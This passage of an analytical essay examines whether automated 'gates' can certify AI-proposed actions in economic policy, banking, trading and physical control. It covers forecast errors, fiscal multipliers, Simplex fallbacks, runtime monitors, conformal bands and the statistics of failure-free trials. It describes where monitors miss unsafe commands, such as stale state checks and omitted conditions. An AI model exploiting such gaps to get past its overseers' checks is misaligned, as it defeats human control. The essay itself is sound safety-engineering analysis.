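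Outside economists' one-year inflation forecasts had errors about 10% larger than the bank's over the decade, and a simple model that used only past inflation had errors about 20% larger. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) also found the bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks. However, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) attributes the errors to slow reactions as well as unpredictable shocks. It shows that a series of growing errors in the same direction contained enough information to estimate how the trend had changed. Both findings can be true, because all the forecasters may have reacted too slowly.

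The bank's forecasts in calm years make the model look better than it is. In 2015–19, its forecasts for three years ahead had slightly smaller errors than those for one year ahead, at 0.5 points against 0.6. This may be because policymakers adjust interest rates to bring inflation back to 2%, which helps the forecasts come true. The record therefore reflects the policymakers' actions as well as the model, and is weak evidence that the model could predict the effects of an unusual interest rate proposed by an AI system.

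### What the Bank of England changed

After its errors in forecasting inflation, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His 2024 review found that the bank's forecasts had lost about as much accuracy as those of other major central banks, but also that its software was outdated and its main model had weaknesses. Bernanke recommended publishing alternative scenarios and regularly explaining significant forecast errors.

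The bank has since improved how its model handles energy and changed its estimate of how quickly interest rates affect the economy. It also published its first report under the new approach to evaluating forecasts. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details, and the bank has released the code. The Bank of England's February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* includes simulations of different interest-rate policies and a section on risks.

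The central forecast used to represent the policy committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority only has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. In February 2026, the committee voted 5–4 to keep interest rates at 3.75%. All nine experts had the same analysis, so the analysis did not settle the decision. A gate could not work this way, because it needs one model or an agreed set of models to determine whether an action passes.

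### A certificate for inflation

Suppose a gate has to keep inflation within 1 point of a 2% target, one year from now. An AI system proposes an interest rate for which the model predicts exactly 2%. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, inflation stays within the limits with probability

P(−1 ≤ error ≤ 1) ≈ 68%

No proposal can have a higher chance of staying within the limits, because the predicted outcome of this one is already in the middle of the range. If the model predicted 2.5%, the chance would fall to about 62%. If the gate required 99% certainty, it would reject every proposal, including leaving interest rates unchanged. A proposal could pass only if the standard deviation were below 0.39 points or the limits were at least 2.6 points either side of the target.

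The next table repeats the calculation with the recorded errors, again assuming that they are normal and average zero.

| Forecast record | Typical error | Chance of staying within 1 point | Distance needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, one year ahead, 2015–19 | 0.6 | 90% | 1.5 points |
| Figures published by the Federal Reserve, next year | 1.6 | 47% | 4.1 points |
| Bank of England, one year ahead, 2022–25 | 3.7 | 21% | 9.5 points |

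The gate could not have certified the action at 99% even in the calmest period, and in the most turbulent one it would have needed limits so wide that the certificate was useless. The true figures are probably worse, because large economic errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, and the bank's errors in 2022–25 were mostly in one direction.

Better models might reduce the error, but proving them reliable enough would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a gate's forecasts stay within the limits at least 99% of the time, economists would need 299 independent successes in a row. With one independent result a year, that would take about three centuries, and the economy would certainly change in that time.

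A specification that limits only the harm an action adds would avoid some of this difficulty, because an unexpected rise in gas prices raises inflation with or without the action. But the gate would still have to predict the action's effect, and economists have also been badly wrong about such effects.

### Budget cuts in Europe

The best-documented example comes from the debt crisis that followed the 2008 financial crash. From 2010, many European governments cut spending and raised taxes. Forecasters assumed this would slow growth somewhat. Economists express the size of this effect as a fiscal multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.5, a cut worth 1% of GDP lowers GDP by 0.5%.

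Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested whether the forecasters had used the right multipliers. Both economists worked at the IMF. They took its April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies and fitted

growth error = α + β × planned tightening

The growth error is actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus the forecast. Planned tightening is the forecast improvement in the budget balance over those two years, as a percentage of GDP and adjusted for the state of the economy. If the forecasters' multipliers had been right, the forecasts would have correctly accounted for the effect of the planned tightening, and β would be about zero.

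Instead, β was −1.095, so each additional 1% of GDP in planned tightening went with growth about 1 point lower relative to forecast. The estimate for α was 0.775, so on average a country that planned no tightening grew 0.8 points more than forecast, while one that planned tightening of 3% of GDP grew 2.5 points less. In countries that planned larger cuts, consumption and investment were lower than expected and unemployment was higher.

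Critics suspected that a few extreme cases had produced the result. Without Germany and Greece, which had the largest policy changes, β shrank to −0.78 but remained statistically significant. Another objection is that the countries with the deepest problems planned the biggest cuts, and those problems, rather than the cuts, caused the disappointing growth. When Blanchard and Leigh added measures of debt, banking trouble and default risk that forecasters could have seen in early 2010, β barely changed.

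According to a review on VoxEU, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, argued that the result depended on Greece, and that forecasters' main mistake was instead to assume that the euro crisis would fade and governments' borrowing costs would fall. Blanchard and Leigh object to using later borrowing costs as an explanation, because weak growth caused by the cuts could itself have raised those costs. This objection is sound, but it means that the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

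Economists also dispute the size of the real multiplier. Blanchard and Leigh reasoned that forecasters had assumed about 0.5, so the true figure must have been well above 1. Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues put it below 1 in *What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis* (2018). They had better evidence of what forecasters had assumed, because the European Commission had published forecasts with and without the cuts it recommended. The difference between these forecasts showed that the Commission had assumed a multiplier of only about 0.25 between 2009 and 2011.

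Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022) argue in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers* that the analysis must also account for the cuts that governments actually made. They find that multipliers were underestimated mainly in 2011. Their best estimate of the multiplier never exceeds 1, and they reject the claim that austerity had large unanticipated effects. Blanchard and Leigh had found that countries with bigger plans did not overshoot them. The studies disagree about how large the mistake was and how long it lasted, but all find that forecasters underestimated the effect of austerity for at least part of the crisis.

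A gate that assumed the same multipliers would have made the same mistake. Suppose its specification limited the loss of GDP to 2%, and a government proposed cuts worth 3% of GDP. The loss would be 0.75% with a multiplier of 0.25 and 1.5% with a multiplier of 0.5, so the gate would approve the cuts in either case. If the true multiplier was 0.9, the loss would be 2.7%. If it was 1.6, which is the assumed 0.5 plus the estimated error, the loss would be 4.8%.

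A gate that checked past forecasts would not have detected that the fiscal multipliers were too low for the crisis. Blanchard and Leigh found no such error in forecasts from 1997 to 2008. Multipliers probably rose in the crisis because interest rates were already near zero, so central banks could not cut them further to offset the damage, and because many households and firms could not borrow. The old estimates had been roughly right for a decade, but they were too low when governments were making unusually large cuts.

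The Commission's assumed multiplier rose to about two-thirds in 2012–15, and the re-estimate on VoxEU found no sign of the earlier error in the forecasts for the last two periods it added, which ended in 2015. This could mean that forecasters had learned, that multipliers had fallen, or both.

### One British budget

Economists can learn little from a single policy, as a recent British case shows. The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent budget forecaster, examines the office's October 2024 forecast. The government had just announced a budget that would add £35 billion to borrowing in 2025–26. The office's standard first-year multipliers are 1.0 for public investment and 0.33 for tax changes, and they fade to zero by the fifth year of the forecast. After adjusting for an economy already close to capacity, the office estimated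 that the budget would raise demand by 0.6% of GDP.

Some economists argued that these multipliers were too low. Growth in 2025 was 1.4%, compared with a forecast of 2%. The Office for Budget Responsibility thinks it unlikely that it underestimated the budget's effect, because growth fell short by about as much as the whole boost it had expected. But it lists other possible causes of the shortfall, such as American trade policy, energy prices and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. If these took a full point off growth, the budget's true effect could have been larger than forecast, and twenty months after the budget economists still could not tell whether it was.

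Governments can also make a forecast wrong by changing policy. In March 2024, the office predicted borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. Much of the difference came from higher-than-expected inflation and interest rates, and from extra spending in the October budget. The office has to assume that the government will keep to its stated policies, so its forecast could not include that spending.

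### AI forecasters and simulated households

Early tests of language models looked promising. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked Google's PaLM model to forecast US inflation as if it were making the forecasts on various dates between 2019 and 2023. Its errors were smaller than professional forecasters' in most years, though it may have learned some of the answers from its training text.

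Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that language models could recall many past economic figures exactly, and that telling them to ignore everything after a given date did not reliably stop them. Only forecasts made before the outcome provide a clean test of forecasting ability, and these accumulate slowly.

AI has not yet clearly reduced the errors in official forecasts. The improvements that the Bank of England highlights concern energy, how quickly interest rates take effect and the monitoring of supply. AI may help most in estimating the current state of the economy, by extracting information from company reports and prices before official statistics appear. Above all, economists lack enough examples of recessions and policy changes to learn from, and AI can't easily supply more.

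Simulated populations address the Lucas critique more directly, because simulated people can respond to a new policy. Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built the *AI Economist*, in which learning programs play both the workers and the government that taxes them. The learned tax system scored 16% higher than a standard formula on a combined measure of equality and output. Some simulated workers learned to shift income between periods to pay less tax, a response that a fitted equation might well miss. But the simulation was a simple game of gathering materials and building houses, so the 16% does not apply to any real country.

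Language models can make the simulated people more lifelike. In *EconAgent* (2024), Nian Li and colleagues used a language model to set how much each of 100 simulated people would work and spend. The simulated economy reproduced familiar relations between unemployment, inflation and growth. This is weak evidence that the simulated people behave realistically, because the model may have been trained on textbooks that describe those relations.

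Joon Sung Park and colleagues came closer to testing real behaviour in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later. That is impressive for opinions, but people were interviewed under existing policies and may not know how they would react to very different ones.

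A gate's designers would need to test such a population on policies introduced after the language model was trained. They also couldn't assume that errors average out in a large population. If one language model simulates every household as slightly too willing to spend, total spending will be proportionally just as biased with a million households as with a thousand.

### Bank liquidity and trading limits

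Some financial actions need no forecast of the whole economy. Banks, for example, must keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The international rule is

liquid assets ÷ expected net outflow over 30 days ≥ 100%

Regulators set the share of each kind of deposit that a bank must assume customers will withdraw. Suppose a bank holds £20 billion in liquid assets, £100 billion in household deposits with an assumed withdrawal rate of 5%, and £30 billion in uninsured company deposits with a rate of 40%. The expected outflow is £17 billion, so the ratio of liquid assets to outflow is 118%. If an AI system proposes moving £4 billion of the liquid assets into long-term loans, the ratio would drop to 94% and the gate blocks the transfer. The gate can check every transaction because it needs only the bank's own accounts.

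A bank with such a certificate obeys the rule but could still fail in a run. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. The 40% assumption for a whole month would have been far too low. The bank was exempt from the full rule, and a Federal Reserve review estimated that the bank would not have met it. A gate enforcing the full rule might therefore have forced the bank to hold more liquid assets, but not nearly enough to cover the withdrawals requested over those two days.

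Stock exchanges use an even simpler check, based only on prices. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. The rule worked as designed four times in March 2020.

Fixed rules are still subject to the Lucas critique. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, it closed after less than half an hour of trading. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt trapped them, and regulators suspended the rule that week. A gate can verify that a halt follows the rule, but regulators have to learn from experience whether the rule calms the market.

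Limits on a single trading firm are the easiest to enforce. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. A hard limit on the total value of the firm's positions would have stopped the program early, regardless of how the market moved. A gate can credibly apply such limits to every order from an AI trader. It can't rule out a crash caused by many firms selling at once, each within its own limits, so exchanges also need trading halts.

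### Interest rates and budgets

A gate can't credibly certify that an interest rate or a national budget will keep inflation, growth or unemployment within narrow limits a year ahead. A gate can still reject some budget plans using identities alone. For government debt,

new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + deficit before interest

where r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth of GDP including inflation, and the ratios and deficit are shares of GDP. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 4% and the deficit before interest is 3% of GDP. The debt ratio will then rise unless GDP grows by at least 7.2% a year. If the economy has averaged 4%, the gate can refuse a plan that promises stable debt, without forecasting next year's growth.

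Searching for the plan with the best predicted growth favours plans about which the model is too optimistic. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of optimism, and found that recessions and budget problems were more likely in countries whose past growth forecasts had been too optimistic. A gate should therefore use a cautious growth forecast that comes from outside the AI system and stays the same for every plan.

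Interest rates also lack a safe fallback. If a gate blocks a proposal, leaving the rate unchanged is also a policy, and in 2022 it would have been a poor one. Blocked proposals should go to the committee that normally sets the rate. An AI system could help the committee by running each option through several models and showing which assumptions change the result, but the committee should make the decision.

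Governments could collect better evidence about narrower policies. In 2008, the United States sent out tax rebates on dates that depended on the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. Economists could compare households that had received the money with similar ones still waiting for it, and estimate how much of it people spent. A gate could use such an estimate to predict how a similar rebate would affect household spending, but not how far prices would rise once everyone had the money.

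## Noticing in time that a model no longer fits

Each of the six systems described so far has models that fail in some conditions. Supporters of gates reply that a model doesn't have to be right forever, because software can keep comparing its predictions with measurements and hand control to something simpler when they disagree. This works well when the monitor can react before the machine reaches danger, but badly when the first sign of a mismatch is the harm itself.

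### A trusted controller in reserve

Engineers first developed the Simplex architecture to upgrade control and radar software safely while it was running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described plants that kept outdated programs because a bug in a new one could stop production. They proposed running the new program alongside a simple controller that engineers already trusted, and switching to that controller if the new program drove the plant towards danger. At demonstrations, they invited the audience to insert bugs into a program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the trusted controller kept the pendulum upright.

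Nobody has to verify the advanced controller, so it can be a neural network. The difficulty moves to the switching rule, which can't wait until the system reaches a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but nothing can stop it in time. The rule has to keep the system in recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can still respect every limit. For a car that brakes at b and is a distance d from the wall, these are the speeds up to

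v = √(2bd)

With braking of 8 metres per second squared and 25 metres of road, the highest recoverable speed is 20 metres per second. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the switching speed drops to about 19.2 metres per second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes it as common to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

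Other versions simulate the next step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule that works out what would happen if the advanced controller acted for one more interval and the trusted controller then took over for good. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also check the backup controller's commands at run time, so they don't need to prove it safe in advance. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. Rules calculated in advance take less computing time than these checks, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that they become overcautious when engineers can find only a small region from which recovery is certain.

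All these rules assume accurate measurements, a working switch and a correct model of what the trusted controller can do. The original Simplex design protects against a bad controller, but not against an incorrect model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the highest recoverable speed at 25 metres is 14 metres per second, and a rule that still uses 20 will switch too late.

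### Checking that a proof still applies

A safety proof is about a model, whatever the model is called. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that renaming a proof file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" makes no car safer. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed a method for deriving from a finished proof the conditions that measurements must meet for the proof to apply to the real system.

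Their example is a water tank that holds at most m litres and now contains x. A controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, and acts at least once every ε seconds. The tank can't overflow before the next action if

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If a 10-litre tank holds 9.6 litres and the controller acts every half second, the inflow must be at most 0.8 litres per second to prevent an overflow. ModelPlex turns this rule into a controller monitor, which replaces any larger inflow with a safe one.

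The proof also assumes that the water level changes exactly as the chosen inflow implies. A second check, the model monitor, tests this assumption. If the tank contains 5 litres and the inflow is 0.6 litres per second, it should contain 5.3 litres half a second later. If the sensor shows 5.4, more water is entering than the model allows for. The proof then no longer applies, so the fallback takes over, even though the tank is only about half full. In practice the monitor needs some tolerance for small effects that the model ignores.

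The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, which is too late if the tank was nearly full. A prediction monitor therefore assumes that the real inflow may differ from the chosen one by up to a stated amount. If that amount is 0.1 litres per second, the permitted inflow at 9.6 litres falls from 0.8 to 0.7. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to produce verified controller programs and monitors, and tried them on ordinary commercial robots.

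Someone still has to supply the bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model, and Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible without one. A small deviation today is also weak evidence that the deviation will stay small if a new mechanism can start suddenly. A model of the T2 reactor could have matched every measurement until the temperature reached 199°C and the second reaction began.

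### A way back before every action

The basic inequality for a gate does not check whether a working fallback will still exist after the action. A predictive safety filter adds this check. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the AI system proposes an input u, such as a motor torque. The filter then searches for a sequence of N inputs that minimises

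‖u − u₀‖

where u₀ is the first input in the sequence. The sequence must keep every predicted state within the limits. It must also end in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, the sequence might be a manoeuvre onto the hard shoulder, and the final region would be standing still there.

If a valid sequence starts with the AI system's own input, the filter passes that input unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest input that still lets the system return to a safe state. If the filter finds no valid sequence, the system follows the rest of the last one the filter found, then hands over to the simple controller.

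Unlike the basic Simplex design, the filter doesn't need a map of all recoverable states, which engineers often can't compute for a complex system. But it has to predict several steps ahead, and errors accumulate. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.1 units and enlarges the existing error by 20%. The total reaches 2.6 units after 10 steps and 18.7 after 20. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by keeping later predicted states farther from the limits. If returning to safety takes many steps, these margins may rule out every action. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum.

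Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later warned, in *Predictive control barrier functions*, that even a minor deviation from the model can make the filter fail, because the system may end up in a state from which the search finds no valid sequence. They add a second search that treats the limits as soft and guides the system back towards states where valid sequences exist. The filter can then still act after an error, but the system may break a limit on the way back.

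### Turning past errors into a band

Prediction monitors and safety filters both need an estimate of how wrong the model can be. Conformal prediction gets one from past errors, without requiring engineers to know what caused them. Suppose a gate has a record of 99 predictions on data that wasn't used to fit the model. Engineers sort the errors by size and use the 95th smallest as the margin on either side of the next prediction. If the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, it has a 95% chance of falling within that margin. The method works with any model, including one that nobody can inspect.

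This depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the past and future errors would not change their statistics. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives financial markets as a case where exchangeability can fail, because new legislation can change how traders behave.

An AI system's own actions can break exchangeability. If it runs power lines closer to their limits than human operators did, the past errors used to set the band come from a less stressed grid. Even if the grid stays the same, the band may be too narrow, because an optimiser tends to select actions whose effects the model predicts badly.

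The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If nine days in ten are calm, a band that contains 99% of outcomes on calm days and only 59% on other days still averages 95%.

Gibbs and Candès developed an adaptive version that changes the width of the band after each result. It updates the miss rate it aims for, αₜ, by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − err)

Here α is the desired miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and err is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next band. An outcome inside the band raises αₜ by 0.0005, which narrows it. In a test on the daily volatility of 12 shares, a fixed α clearly failed for some of them, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive band's coverage, averaged over two years, stayed near the desired 90%.

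The adaptive method doesn't require exchangeable data, but it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same limitation for conformal methods under arbitrary, unknown changes. With the settings above, the actual miss rate after T predictions is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the desired rate. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point takes about 18,100 predictions, which is about five hours at one prediction a second or 50 years at one a day.

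Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the method could miss 23 times in a row before the band became infinitely wide and the gate had to refuse everything. A gate can treat a run of misses as a sign that its model is out of date, but the first miss may already have caused an accident.

### Faster than the harm

For any of these methods to prevent harm, the fallback has to finish its work in time:

detection + switching + settling < time to harm

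The time to harm starts when the real system departs from the model, which may be long before anyone can detect the difference. Settling is the time the fallback needs to bring the system to a tolerable condition.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 that shows why all three parts matter. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the student's F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger and radioed "recover" three times, but had no means of switching control. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings of the student's aircraft and pulled it out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

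Computers can usually switch controllers quickly. Sha and colleagues proved that a group of three computers can remove a faulty controller within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. Detection is often slower because measurements are noisy. Suppose a monitor checks once a second and noise alone crosses its alarm threshold once in 1,000 checks. It will raise about 86 false alarms a day. If it alarms only after three crossings in a row, and the noise is independent from one second to the next, false alarms fall to about one in 30 years. But waiting adds two seconds, a fifth of the time in that dive.

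The Iberian blackout cascaded in about 90 seconds. In a cascade that fast, even an alarm after 30 seconds would leave staff only a minute to choose an action, carry it out and let the voltage settle, so the fallback has to be automatic.

If a policy's effects take a year to appear, monitoring them cannot catch a mistake before the harm begins. If a fix also takes a year to work, detecting and correcting the mistake takes at least two years, and the harm begins after one. Early indicators help only if economists already know how they relate to the eventual effect.

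### Run-time checks on physical equipment

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a Simplex design on a real pendulum balanced by a small neural network. The network ran under Linux, isolated from the monitor and the trusted controller. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combined two angles and their rates of change into an instability index. An index of 0 meant perfect balance, and 1 marked the edge of the region from which the trusted controller should be able to recover. The trusted controller took over at 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. After a hard push, the trusted controller brought the pendulum back to balance.

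The controller had to act every 4 milliseconds, and in 10,000 samples the longest delay in getting a command from the network was 3.976 milliseconds. With so little margin, a command could arrive late, so the monitor also switched when that happened.

However, the monitor checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle have pushed the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time and never saw this happen. They also varied their simulation's parameters by 5% to look for unsafe states that the monitor would count as safe. They found none, but they caution that such sampling isn't an absolute guarantee. In their second test, with a rover in a corridor, they gave the monitor distance limits because equations that cover every hazard are hard to write.

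D'Agati and colleagues measured the risk of checking a command against a delayed copy of a machine's state. They sent commands to restart a production line, of the kind a language-model planner might send, and had an operator's pause arrive shortly after each one. When the check used the delayed copy, 567 of 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line, compared with none when the check ran inside the line's emulated controller. The researchers timed the pauses to probe the effect of the delay, so the rate in a factory could be much lower.

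But that check missed interruptions that had already ended. When the operator paused the line and then resumed it, 285 of 1,000 commands still took effect, because the line was running again by the time of the check. A planner's command may be unsafe after such an interruption, for instance if the operator moved something while clearing a jam. The researchers caught all 1,000 cases by giving the line's state a version number and rejecting any command based on an older version. The version number had to change only when something the command depended on changed. When it also changed whenever any of three unrelated, fast-moving variables did, between 37% and 100% of valid commands never took effect.

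Version numbers don't help if a command leaves out a condition that matters. When a command did not state that the line had to be running, the system released the command after every pause, unless the operator had made that condition compulsory. Because the system approves an invalid action while its software appears to work normally, Or calls this kind of error a silent failure.

### What a clean record can prove

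Zero failures in 1,100 trials does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,100 trials the bound is about 0.27%. D'Agati and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula and report 0.35%.

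For the pendulum, 10,000 samples without a late command give an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of late commands. At 250 commands a second, that rate would still allow one late command every 13 seconds. Successive delays on one computer are also unlikely to be independent, so these samples are weaker evidence than 10,000 independent ones would be.

This rule requires three million failure-free trials to show a failure rate below one in a million, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. Commercial aviation has a much stricter standard for the worst failures, which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for a century without such a failure to show that it meets this standard. Engineers therefore have to analyse the design as well as draw on experience. Mileage driven by driverless cars has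 the same limitation as evidence about rare deaths.

Evidence that a fallback works may accumulate especially slowly because the fallback is seldom needed. If it is needed ten times a year, showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes 30 years without a failure. Operators can shorten this by triggering it deliberately, but these drills have to include the difficult conditions in which it would be needed.

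Splitting the task between a gate and a monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the gate approves a dangerous action at most once in 1,000 decisions, and the monitor and fallback fail to prevent harm in at most one in 1,000 of those cases, then at most one decision in a million leads to harm. To establish these bounds, engineers need about 3,000 successful trials of each part instead of three million of the whole system. The confidence that both bounds hold is about 90%, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

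Engineers must test the monitor on cases where the gate has made a mistake, so they have to create such mistakes deliberately. They can do this for a broken sensor or a stuck valve, but not for a mechanism they don't know about. The monitor also has to be independent of the gate's model, like the safety trips in a chemical plant.
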